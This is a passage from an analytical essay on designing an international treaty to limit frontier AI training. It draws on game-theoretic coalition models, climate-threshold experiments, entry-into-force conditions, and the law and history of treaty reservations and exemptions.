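gain per outsider = k × b

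Suppose N = 20, b = 3 and c = 10. States outside the agreement never restrain themselves, because each would give up 10 to gain 3.

| Members restraining themselves | Gain per member | Gain per outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 | 50 | none left |

A group of three would lose by restraining themselves, so they would give up and everyone would get nothing. Four is the smallest group for which restraint pays. None of the four wants to leave, because the other three would then stop and the state that left would lose its gain of 2. A fifth member would gain 5 inside the agreement but 12 outside it, since the other four would keep restraining themselves, so it would leave. A member of any larger group would do the same. Even with all twenty inside, a state could raise its gain from 50 to 57 by leaving. The stable agreement therefore has four members and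 produces a total gain of 200, a fifth of the 1,000 that full cooperation would bring.

The stable number of members is c divided by b, rounded up, so it falls as restraint becomes more valuable. If b were 6, only two states would join, although full cooperation would give each state 110. If b were 0.6, seventeen would join, but full cooperation would give each state only 2. Barrett reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion with two more elaborate models, one of which let states punish each other over repeated rounds. He found that an agreement does little better than no cooperation when many countries share a resource.

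Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested the theory in a laboratory and found, as predicted, that few players joined when membership obliged them to do what was best for the whole coalition. This result depends on members having nothing to offer or withhold except their restraint. Later models in which unequal states can pay one another produce much larger groups, because a state that gains a lot can pay one that would otherwise stay out.

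Some AI rules would help without full participation. Each government that required its developers to guard against the use of their models for fraud would make everyone a little safer, even if thirty other countries ignored the rule.

### When one defector is enough

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States halted the development of superintelligence, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also agreed to halt but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

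Suppose that each of the twenty states still loses 10 by restraining itself, but that each receives a benefit of 60 only if all twenty do so. When nineteen comply, the last state gains 50 by joining them and nothing by refusing, so it can no longer free-ride. But if any state refuses, those that restrain themselves lose 10 and get nothing in return. Each state's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the others to do, which game theorists call an assurance problem.

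With these numbers, a state should restrain itself if it sees more than a one-in-six chance that every other state will too. If each of nineteen other states has a 90% chance of complying, independently of the rest, the chance that they all comply is only about 14%, which is below that threshold. With four others, it is 66%. An agreement of this kind is therefore easier to sustain while few states are capable of breaking it, which is a reason to deny chips to the rest.

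The old temptation returns, however, for a government that expects to control what it builds.

### Experiments with a danger threshold

Climate negotiators have agreed on a danger threshold, such as two degrees of warming, to try to turn a problem of gradual harm into an assurance problem, in which each country will do its share as long as it expects the others to. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, showed that this should work when countries know exactly where the threshold lies and the loss from crossing it is far larger than the cost of avoiding it, because the threat of that loss then enforces the agreement.

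An earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues seemed to contradict Barrett. Six players received €40 each and had ten rounds in which to put €120 into a common fund. If they fell short, each had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had left. Half of the ten groups failed. Barrett pointed out that the players could not communicate, and that a treaty asking each for €20 would have held. If one player left the treaty, the other five could commit to contributing €84 between them. The player who left would then have to contribute the missing €36 or face a 90% chance of losing the full €40. Either way, that player could expect to end up with €4 instead of €20.

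*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested the theory on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each group member, whoever had bought it. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding. In the basic version, every player lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. A player who bought none while the others bought 15 each would have saved €6 on chips but lost €15.75.

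In a second version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and a computerised wheel picked it after the players had bought their chips. The group could be certain of avoiding the loss only by buying 200. Near that total, an additional expensive chip cost its buyer €1. It returned €0.05 directly to each player and cut the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which was worth another €0.15 to each. The chip was worth €2 to the ten players together, so the group should have bought it, but no individual had a reason to. Two further versions made the size of the loss uncertain as well, between €10 and €20.

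Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the loss. In each of the other two, the group failed because one player broke a pledge. None of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold avoided the loss, and 16 of them bought too few chips to have any chance of doing so. Groups with an uncertain threshold bought about 80 chips on average, compared with just over 150 for groups that knew the threshold. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

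Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then asked how much uncertainty it takes for cooperation to fail. They calculated that buying the last expensive chip stops being worthwhile for the buyer once the possible thresholds span more than about 16 chips. Their results cover 500 students and five ranges with the same midpoint:

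| Where the threshold could lie | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145–155 version, six groups fell short, but each still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. When the range was only ten chips wider, every group suffered the loss. This change in outcomes occurred close to the calculated point.

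The amount of AI computation that would be dangerous is far more uncertain than the threshold in any of these experiments. Negotiators can write an exact compute limit into a treaty, but crossing it would not itself cause the catastrophe, so fear of the catastrophe would not deter a government from going slightly over. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when a danger threshold is this uncertain, governments must create the deterrent themselves, for example through trade restrictions like those in the ozone protocol. Identifying a danger may still help, since *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites experimental evidence that people cooperate more when facing an uncertain threshold than when there is none.

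The players were students risking small sums, and they all accepted the same odds. Governments disagree about whether superintelligence is dangerous, which is a deeper problem than not knowing the exact threshold. But governments can negotiate for years and inspect one another, which the students could not.

### Climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus simulated how large a tariff on outsiders would have to be to make them join a climate agreement. Members of the club agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Without a tariff, no lasting club formed among the 15 regions in the simulation. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, tariffs of a few per cent brought in all or nearly all the regions. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff could not keep every region in the club.

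In the simulations, a region joins if the tariff would hurt it more than the carbon price would, and outsiders are assumed not to retaliate with tariffs of their own. If a country's exports to club members were worth 20% of its national income, a 5% tariff could cost it roughly 1% of that income. That loss might well exceed the cost of testing AI models and reporting incidents, but it would do little to persuade a government that expected advanced AI to transform its economy or its army.

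### Whether the leading state would join

A state that expects to win a race to superintelligence has less reason to join an agreement than one that expects to lose. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, express this in a formula. Their report is about secure processors, built into AI chips, that could prove what a chip has computed or block forbidden uses. In their model, two powers each value an equal agreement at 1, and value both a catastrophe and defeat in the race at 0. A state gains by joining if

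value of winning × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × chance of winning < 1

In Aarne and Petrie's example, winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Joining is then worthwhile for any state with less than a 74% chance of winning. They suggest that even a leader with an 80% chance might plausibly join, but with these values racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to that leader, compared with 1 for joining. Joining would be worthwhile only if the leader put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%.

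The other power could also offer the leader better terms. Racing is worth only 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 to the other power, so it could concede a lot and still prefer the agreement. The leader would need only slightly more than 1.08 to prefer it too.

The result depends heavily on the value of winning. Aarne and Petrie note that a state which valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would value winning at between 2 and 10. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between that and near indifference to further gains. At a value of 3, even two evenly matched powers would race, since 3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.35. Even a state certain to win would stay in the agreement if the risk were high enough. When winning is worth 1.5, that threshold is one-third under the inequality, although a formula in the report's text gives two-thirds.

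Treating defeat as no better than extinction also makes joining look more attractive than it probably is, as the paper acknowledges. If defeat were worth 0.3, a state with a 70% chance of winning would already prefer to race.

How the Parties enforce the agreement also affects the calculation. If they only monitor one another, each can respond quickly to a breach, so a state gains little by cheating. If chips block forbidden training, cheating is harder, but a state that found a flaw in the hardware could get far ahead while its rivals' chips still restricted their training. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility could make states less willing to sign.

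Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions behind the usual case for racing are reasons not to race. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. If so, a rival with nuclear weapons would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a great power would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and the few people who did control it could overthrow their own democracy. They conclude that a well-informed government should prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

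They illustrate this with a game in which each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table fits their argument only if the second player's payoff is listed first.) Each side should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so even inspections that are far from perfect could be good enough.

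This conclusion depends on racing alone being worth 2. If it were worth 9, each side would need to be more than 50% confident in the other. If it were worth 11, each side would race whatever it expected the other to do, and no amount of inspection would help. Katzke and Futerman also describe how an agreement could fail even between governments that fear the technology. Suppose the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead. To change that decision, inspections would have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10%.

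Whether the United States would join depends mostly on how much governments value winning, which neither paper measures. In November 2026, President Trump said that the winner of the AI race simply wins, which suggests a higher value than either paper assumes. Both models also leave out third countries, which would make any agreement between two powers less valuable if they caught up.

### Conditions for entry into force

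An entry-into-force condition can provide some of the assurance that states need in these models, because it lets a state ratify early without having to restrain itself alone.

In Barrett's free-riding game, a rule that all twenty states must join would make every state decisive, because each would gain 50 by joining and nothing by refusing. But the twentieth state would find the rule hard to believe, because once the other nineteen had ratified, each of them would gain 47 by dropping the condition and going ahead.

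| Treaty | Who had to consent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states | In force March 1970, 20 months after opening for signature |
| Montreal Protocol | 11 states or more, with at least two-thirds of estimated 1986 world consumption of the listed gases | In force January 1989, 15 months after adoption |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All of 44 named states | Not in force 30 years after opening for signature |
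| Kyoto Protocol on climate change | 55 states, including industrialised states with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | In force February 2005, seven years after adoption |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 55 states with 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | In force November 2016, 11 months after adoption |

The test-ban treaty can take effect only after ratification by every state that took part in the final negotiations in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors. Several nuclear-armed states wanted to be sure that the treaty would bind India, Pakistan and Israel as well as themselves. India objected to making the treaty depend on its consent and refused to sign. Pakistan and North Korea have not signed either. The United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. These nine states have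 kept the treaty from binding the more than 170 that have ratified it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force. Its network of monitoring stations operates anyway, but nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. A similar delay would do more harm to an AI agreement that relied on inspectors in data centres. Governments could reduce that harm by agreeing to apply parts of the text provisionally, which Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows.

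Under a condition based on shares, only a large state can block a treaty alone, because the other states together must fall short of the required share. Blocking the Paris Agreement required states with more than 45% of world emissions. On the UN's list, China had about 20% and the United States about 18%, so even together they could not have blocked it. The agreement also took effect quickly in large part because its requirements were modest, since every country sets its own target.

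The Kyoto Protocol shows how one state's refusal to join can give another a veto. The United States had 36% of the emissions that counted toward the 55% threshold for entry into force, and Russia had 17%. After the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, the remaining states could reach the threshold only with Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

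### What an AI condition would count

Computing capacity is the obvious equivalent of emissions or CFC consumption. Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the United States hosted about 75% of the capacity in their data as of March 2025, and China about 15%. A two-thirds rule like Montreal's would let the United States and a group of small countries bring the treaty into force without China. To make both indispensable, a rule would have to require more than the roughly 85% of capacity located outside China.

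Such a rule would be fragile. The data covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and construction since then may have changed the shares. The leading machines were doubling in performance about every nine months, so a fixed reference year, which worked for CFCs, would soon be out of date. Negotiators would also have to decide which country's share should include a data centre in Malaysia that an American company owns and a Chinese company rents. A government could use that choice to make itself indispensable or to avoid being counted.

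A state's share of capacity is also a poor guide to what it can build. China had a fifth of the American capacity in the 2025 data, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses a 2026 estimate by Emberson that Chinese models are only around seven months behind American ones. Chinese developers can make up for some of the shortage with better methods and rented chips, and any developer can copy a model whose weights are public.

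The number of capable states will probably grow. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed for a given level of performance had been halving roughly every eight months. At that rate, a country with a hundredth of the computation behind today's best model could match that model in about four and a half years. It might do so sooner if it could buy the chips. Finke cites a frontier data centre that took about four months to build. A fixed list of capable states, like the test-ban treaty's, could therefore be incomplete soon after an AI treaty took effect.

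Some countries' membership matters because they make chips or the machines that produce them. Finke analyses an agreement between the members of NATO and China. It would cover the Dutch supplier of the most advanced chipmaking machines but not South Korea, Japan or Taiwan, though Taiwan would need a special arrangement in any case. Without those three, the parties would hold most of the world's computing capacity but could not track every new chip from the factory.

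For a limit on training, the entry-into-force condition in the Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably a better model than one based on a share of world capacity. A treaty that followed this model would require ratification by the United States and China, plus a modest number of other states. This would give each of the two a veto, but they already have one in practice, because neither is likely to stop training while the other continues. The treaty could also require ratification by South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which would give each of them a veto too, or it could leave them off the list and rely on American and Chinese pressure to bring them in. Duties that are useful even when few states accept them, such as reporting incidents, could begin with the first two ratifications.

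## Reservations

A government can sometimes join a treaty without accepting all of it by attaching a reservation. A reservation is a statement, made when the government signs, ratifies or accedes, that excludes or changes the legal effect of some provisions for that government. Governments would have several reasons to seek reservations to an AI treaty. A defence ministry might want to keep training its own models, and a parliament might refuse to let foreign inspectors into a data centre that the country's intelligence services use.

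### The default rules

Articles 19 to 23 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) apply where a treaty has no rules of its own on reservations. Article 19 bars a reservation if the treaty prohibits it or permits only certain others. In other cases, a state may not make a reservation that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

A state making a reservation must notify the other states that have joined the treaty, or are entitled to join, in writing. If it makes the reservation when signing, it must repeat it when ratifying. It normally cannot add a reservation later. The International Law Commission's *Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011), non-binding guidelines from a UN body of legal experts, allows a late reservation only if the treaty provides for it or no other contracting state opposes it.

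Each of the other states then decides for itself how to react:

| Reaction | Effect between that state and the reserving state |
|---|---|
| It accepts | The treaty applies, and the reservation changes the provision for both |
| It says nothing for twelve months | The same as acceptance |
| It objects | The treaty applies, without the reserved provision to the extent of the reservation |
| It objects and says that it refuses treaty relations | The treaty does not apply between the two |

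A state has twelve months to object to a reservation, counted from the day it is notified. A state that joins the treaty after that period has until the day it joins. One acceptance is enough to make the reserving state's consent to the treaty effective, and because silence counts as acceptance, almost every reserving state gets one. If a reservation only removes a duty, an ordinary objection has the same practical effect as acceptance, because the duty no longer applies between the two states either way.

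Other states can also invoke a reservation against the state that made it. When Libya joined the convention on diplomatic relations in 1977, it reserved the right to ask for a suspicious diplomatic bag to be opened and to send it back if the embassy refused. Britain did not object. In 1984, someone inside the Libyan mission in London shot dead a police officer, Yvonne Fletcher. Britain could have invoked Libya's reservation against the bags that the mission's staff took home, but it let them leave unopened.

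Two exceptions could matter for AI. If few states negotiated a treaty, and each agreed to be bound only because the whole text would apply to everyone, a reservation needs the acceptance of all the parties. If the treaty sets up an international organisation, a reservation needs the acceptance of that organisation's competent organ.

### The Genocide Convention opinion

The object-and-purpose test comes from a dispute over the Genocide Convention of 1948. The Soviet Union, several of its allies and the Philippines attached reservations, mostly to Article IX, under which one Party can take another to the International Court of Justice. Other governments objected. Under the practice the UN had inherited from the League of Nations, a single objection kept the reserving state out of the treaty. Latin American states followed a looser practice, in which the treaty applied between the reserving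 state and any state that accepted the reservation. The General Assembly asked the Court which rule to use.

In *Reservations to the Convention on Genocide* (1951), the International Court of Justice held by seven votes to five that a state could be a party to the treaty despite objections to its reservation, if the reservation was compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The majority reasoned that the General Assembly had wanted as many states as possible to join a treaty with a humanitarian aim, and that an objection to a minor reservation should not exclude a state completely. But it also reasoned that the treaty's drafters could not have meant to give up that aim to gain more members.

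The Court left each state to judge compatibility for itself, so two governments can reach opposite conclusions about whether a third is a party. Four of the dissenting judges wanted to keep the unanimity rule, partly because they thought the new test was too subjective to apply. The International Law Commission initially advised against using the test for treaties in general, but it changed its mind in the 1960s, and the Vienna conference wrote the test into Article 19.

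Reservations to Article IX of the Genocide Convention still keep cases out of the International Court of Justice. In 2006 the Court upheld Rwanda's reservation because it concerned the Court's jurisdiction and left the duty not to commit genocide intact. In May 2025 the Court dropped Sudan's case against the United Arab Emirates because the Emirates had made a similar reservation. Michael Becker, a legal scholar, argues that the many early reservations have firmly established the Court's role as optional. The University of Birmingham's *From Rwanda to Sudan* replies that the question is more complex, and that only an analysis of state practice and general treaty law could settle it.

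An AI treaty could face the same problem with inspections. A government might accept the cap on training but enter a reservation to the articles that let other Parties verify its compliance. By the Court's reasoning about Rwanda, that would leave the main duty intact. But that reasoning fits poorly if other Parties accepted the cap only because they could verify it. The preamble to the draft by Scher and colleagues would help a state that wanted to object, because it recognises that the agreement's stability depends on being able to verify every Party's compliance.

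### Interpretative declarations

A state may also issue an interpretative declaration, which explains what it takes a provision to mean. Such a declaration does not alter the state's duties, so the rules on reservations do not apply. The International Law Commission classifies a statement by the legal effect its author wants, whatever the author calls it. If a state makes its reading a condition of joining, the rules on reservations apply to the declaration.

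If a government declared that it understood "training run" to exclude the fine-tuning of existing models, this "understanding" would be a reservation, because the definition in the draft by Scher and colleagues expressly includes fine-tuning. A government's promise to inspect its own data centres by a method it considers equivalent to the treaty's would also be a reservation. A statement about which ministry will run the inspections would not be, provided that other Parties' rights stayed the same.

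### Whether a state can lose its reservation and stay bound

A municipal police board fined Marlène Belilos for taking part in an unauthorised demonstration in Lausanne in 1981. No court could fully re-examine the facts, and she complained that this violated her right to a fair hearing under the European Convention on Human Rights. Switzerland relied on a 1974 interpretative declaration in which it had accepted only a final judicial check on decisions by public authorities.

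In *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights treated a declaration that Switzerland had attached to its ratification of the European Convention on Human Rights as a reservation and found it invalid. It was too general, and Switzerland had not described the law it was meant to protect, as the Convention requires. The judges held that Switzerland remained bound by the Convention without the reservation, since the country clearly regarded itself as a party in any case. Lawyers call this approach severability.

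The objection to severability is that a state can be bound only by what it has agreed to. In 1994 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said it would normally sever unacceptable reservations. The United States, Britain and France all protested. A state that made its reservation a condition of joining has arguably consented either to the treaty with the reservation or to nothing. Ryan Goodman, an American law professor, replied in *Human Rights Treaties, Invalid Reservations, and State Consent* (2002) that most governments would rather lose a reservation than their membership, so severing it usually respects what they want.

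Under the International Law Commission's 2011 guide, an invalid reservation has no effect, and the state that made it is presumed to remain bound by the treaty without it, unless the state has shown that it would not have joined on those terms. The state may say so at any time, but should do so within a year if a monitoring body has found the reservation invalid. Acceptance by another government does not make the reservation valid. The Commission explains in its commentary that two states may not agree between themselves to set aside a provision on which the whole treaty's purpose depends, and that accepting such a reservation would amount to the same thing.

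Severing a reservation can lead a state to leave a treaty. After *Belilos*, a proposal to leave the European Convention failed by a single vote in the upper house of the Swiss parliament. In 1998 Trinidad and Tobago withdrew from the protocol that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, then rejoined with a reservation excluding complaints from prisoners on death row. The Committee refused to apply the reservation in 1999, and the country withdrew for good in 2000. Its withdrawal hurt prisoners there, but the protocol kept working elsewhere. An AI treaty might not survive the loss of a country with large data centres.

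### The 1925 Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol prohibits the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. It has no clause on reservations, and dozens of states attached them. France's 1926 reservation became a model. Under it, France would be bound only towards other parties, and would cease to be bound towards any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke the ban. Britain and the Soviet Union made similar reservations. The United States joined only in 1975 and kept the right to retaliate in kind against gas, but not against germ weapons.

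These reservations turned the Protocol largely into a ban on first use. A government that used gas released its enemy from the ban, which gave it some reason not to use gas first. Because the Protocol did not prohibit making or storing gas, governments could keep stocks to make the threat of retaliation credible. Germany and Britain both held large stocks in the Second World War and did not use them against each other on the battlefield, although military doubts about the usefulness of gas may also explain that. The threat of retaliation did not protect countries without gas, such as Ethiopia, where Italy used mustard gas in 1935 and 1936, when both were parties to the Protocol.

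Many parties to the 1925 Geneva Protocol reserved the right to use chemical weapons if an enemy used them first. A similar reservation to a training cap would let a Party exceed the cap once someone else had. To make that threat credible, the Party would want to keep a large cluster ready, and that cluster could complete a forbidden run within days. A secret training run is also harder to notice than a gas attack. A government might learn of it only after the model was finished, when retaliation would mean training a second dangerous model.

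### The Chemical Weapons Convention and the US Senate

The Chemical Weapons Convention closed the gap left by the Geneva Protocol. Parties promise never to use chemical weapons "under any circumstances", which rules out retaliation, and must destroy their stocks. Article XXII forbids reservations to the Convention's articles and allows reservations to its annexes only if they are compatible with the Convention's object and purpose.

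The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, in a resolution with 28 conditions. The first required the president to tell the other Parties that the Senate reserved its constitutional right to attach reservations, despite Article XXII, which bars reservations to the treaty's articles. Another required him to certify that no chemical sample taken in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory for analysis. Congress put this restriction into the implementing law of 1998, which also allowed the president to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security.

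Yet the Convention gives a Party no right to refuse a challenge inspection, which another Party can demand at short notice if it suspects cheating. In the 1998 law, the United States therefore appears to claim a power it does not have under the treaty. It did not call any of this a reservation. When a treaty forbids reservations, the International Law Commission would presume that a statement is not one, unless the statement is meant to change the state's duties under the treaty.

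Since domestic law is no excuse for breaking a treaty, a president who refused a challenge inspection would put the United States in breach. This conflict has not arisen in practice because no Party is known to have requested such an inspection. Critics of the law warned that other countries could copy it. It is a worrying example for AI agreements, since a ban on reservations did not stop the legislature from writing its exceptions into domestic law, and the senators' main worries, secrets and foreign inspectors, would be stronger for a data centre than for a chemical plant.

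### The women's rights convention

The Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW), adopted in 1979, has 189 parties and some of the broadest reservations attached to any major treaty. Article 28 prohibits reservations incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose, but the committee that monitors the treaty cannot make a binding ruling on whether a reservation is incompatible. Article 29 allows the International Court of Justice to settle disputes about the treaty, but a state may opt out when it joins. Several states have entered reservations to Article 2, the basic duty to end discrimination, or Article 16, on equality in marriage and the family. When Saudi Arabia ratified in 2000, it declared that it had no obligation to observe any term that conflicted with Islamic law.

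Several European governments objected that a reservation this open-ended made it impossible to tell what Saudi Arabia had agreed to. Most of them still accepted that the treaty was in force between them and Saudi Arabia. Reciprocity gave the objecting states no remedy, because Sweden, for example, gains nothing from a right to discriminate against women in Sweden. Some governments have given up reservations as their own laws changed. Tunisia notified the UN in 2014 that it was withdrawing its specific reservations, including those on nationality and marriage. Under Article 22 of the Vienna Convention, a state can withdraw a reservation without any other state's consent.

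### Studies of reservations

Most treaties attract few reservations. *Reservations to Multilateral Treaties* (Gamble, 1980) examined more than a thousand agreements concluded between 1919 and 1971 and found that about 85% had none. Later research is mainly about human rights. *Reserving Rights* (Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky, 2020) found that states are more likely to reserve against provisions that demand more of them. In an AI treaty, those would be the cap on training and the inspections.

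It is hard to establish whether allowing reservations brings in more members, because negotiators decide whether to allow them partly by guessing who will join. A simple comparison of treaties with and without them therefore proves little. The closest good evidence concerns a different kind of flexibility. In *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (2008), Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt studied anti-dumping duties, which let a government raise tariffs on imports sold at unfairly low prices. States whose domestic laws allowed these duties were more likely to join the World Trade Organization and accepted tighter limits on their tariffs. But an anti-dumping duty applies to one product and other governments can challenge it, whereas a reservation lasts until the state that made it withdraws it.

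A ban on reservations does not necessarily limit a treaty's membership. The Montreal Protocol forbids reservations, and every UN member has joined it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids reservations to its articles, has slightly more parties than CEDAW, which allows them. However, the Protocol and the Convention also restricted trade with non-parties to push states to join.

Eric Neumayer's *Qualified Ratification* (2007) found that liberal democracies attach more reservations, understandings and declarations to human rights treaties than other states do. One explanation is that they expect their courts to enforce what they sign, while dictatorships can ratify treaties and ignore them. Comparing compliance between reserving states and others could therefore make reservations look harmless, or even beneficial, when the difference was due to the kind of government. A duty excluded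 by a reservation can still matter. The United States joined the treaty on civil and political rights in 1992 with a reservation allowing it to execute people for crimes committed as minors, and some US states continued to do so until the Supreme Court stopped them in 2005.

### A defence reservation to a training cap

Suppose that three states, A, B and C, agree never to train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. A reserves the right to exceed the cap for defence, and B and C say nothing for twelve months. Under the ordinary Vienna rules, their duties are now:

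| | Civilian training above the cap | Defence training above the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Between A and B | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Between A and C | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Between B and C | Forbidden | Forbidden |

If B trains a large military model, A has no ground for complaint, but C does, because A's reservation changes nothing between B and C. Reciprocity is therefore of no use to B. Britain could have applied Libya's rule to Libyan diplomatic bags alone, but B cannot exceed the cap only in relation to A, because the same training run would breach its obligation to C.

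If Party A makes a reservation to the cap, Party B might still be bound by the cap towards A. A reservation normally releases the other Parties towards the Party that made it, but the International Law Commission's guide makes an exception for duties that do not work reciprocally, and its commentary includes some disarmament treaties among its examples. A's reservation releases only A if each Party owes the cap to all the others together.

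B's other options are not much better. An ordinary objection would leave the table unchanged. If B refused treaty relations with A, A would no longer owe B even the civilian cap, and B would still owe C the full cap. If C refused as well, A would be outside the treaty and free to train anything. B could have made the same reservation as A before it ratified, but a later one would stand only if nobody opposed it. Governments that foresee this have a reason to ratify last, when they can still match the others' reservations.

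B and C would do better to argue that A needed the acceptance of every party, because so few states negotiated the treaty and none would have accepted the cap unless it bound the others in full. A single objection would then keep A out of the treaty until it dropped the reservation. B or C would have to object in time, since silence counts as acceptance here too. The argument would be weaker if a hundred states had negotiated the treaty.

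They could also argue that the reservation defeats the treaty's purpose. If the treaty exists to prevent a superintelligence that would threaten everyone, whether the military or a company trains it makes no difference. A's reservation sets no upper limit. It also gives A a reason to close its military data centres to inspectors, who then couldn't tell whether civilian developers were using them. In the example from the previous section in which one defector is enough, B and C would each lose 10 through their restraint and gain nothing from it.

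A would reply that whether its reservation is permissible depends on how the treaty describes its purpose. If the aim is to slow a commercial race or make civilian AI safer, a defence exception leaves most of the agreement in place. If A's companies do nearly all of its frontier training, binding them is worth more than leaving A outside, and the 1951 opinion gives weight to wide participation. A could add that even the treaty's drafters may accept some training above a cap. The draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, lets its technical body permit runs above the cap for purposes the body considers safe, such as self-driving cars or medicine.

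But under that draft, the technical body grants the exception and supervises the run, and the United States and China can veto it. A's reservation would let A decide alone. If the treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, an unlimited reservation for defence would almost certainly fail the test. A reservation for narrow military systems, with its own ceiling and inspections, would have a fair chance of passing.

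### A draft with no reservations clause

The fifteen articles drafted by Scher and colleagues do not mention reservations, so the default rules would apply. The draft sets up a coalition with an Executive Council, a technical body, a director-general and a budget, which probably makes it the founding treaty of an international organisation. A new member's reservation would then need acceptance by the competent organ, presumably the Executive Council. Since the Council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block any later member's reservation. The rule that treats twelve months of silence as acceptance does not apply to acceptance by an organ.

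If the two founders first concluded the agreement between themselves, neither could make a reservation, because the International Law Commission treats a "reservation" to a bilateral treaty as a request to renegotiate it. If they negotiated it with other states, they could make reservations before the Council existed. Other governments would then have to judge whether those reservations were compatible with the treaty's purpose, with no court to settle the matter.

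Governments might enter reservations to provisions besides the cap. The draft gives a Party 24 hours to admit a challenge inspection, allows other Parties to attack a forbidden project on its territory, and lets the Council amend the treaty without its consent. A state could accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still refuse all three. Scher and colleagues anticipate part of this problem by allowing more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, though they concede that other Parties may find the difference unfair.

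A ban on reservations, like the one in Article XXII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, would settle the legal status of A's defence reservation. A would then have to obtain its exception during the negotiations, where B and C could demand the same exception or ask for something in return. A could also write the exception into its own law, as the US Congress did, and the other Parties might not learn whether A meant to use it until their inspectors arrived.

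## Exemptions, optional parts and signatures without ratification

A government that wants an exemption can also negotiate it into the treaty. An exemption excludes an activity, actor or state from a duty. Unlike a reservation, it is available to every Party that meets its terms, and the others cannot object to it afterwards. How much it excludes in practice depends on who decides whether a case qualifies, and on whether anyone can check.

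### Fuel for naval reactors

The NPT forbids most of its Parties to build nuclear explosives, but it does not forbid other military uses of nuclear material, such as powering a submarine. Inspectors could not follow fuel into a submarine without learning military secrets. Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement therefore lets a state exempt the fuel from inspection while a naval reactor is using it.

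The state must first tell the IAEA what the activity is and promise not to use the material for explosives. It must also confirm that it has not already promised a supplier to use the material only for peaceful purposes. The state and the agency then agree on when inspections will stop and resume, and the state reports the total quantity and composition of the exempt material. The agency consents only to these procedures and has no power to approve or reject the military activity, or to ask for classified details of it.

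No state has yet used paragraph 14. Canada planned nuclear submarines in 1987 but dropped the plan in 1989. Australia is likely to be the first, under AUKUS, its 2021 partnership with the United States and Britain. It plans to buy three to five American submarines from the early 2030s and then build more to a shared design. American submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, and a single reactor holds several hundred kilograms of it, by outside estimates. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb.

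Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and it will receive the fuel inside welded reactors that need no refuelling. Cutting one open would be difficult and conspicuous. Arms-control experts worry more about the precedent than about Australia, because a country that enriched its own uranium could announce a submarine programme and withdraw a large stock from inspection for years. If it diverted some, the agency might find out only when the remaining fuel came back under inspection. Brazil, which enriches uranium and is building a nuclear-powered submarine, has opened talks with the agency on a similar arrangement.

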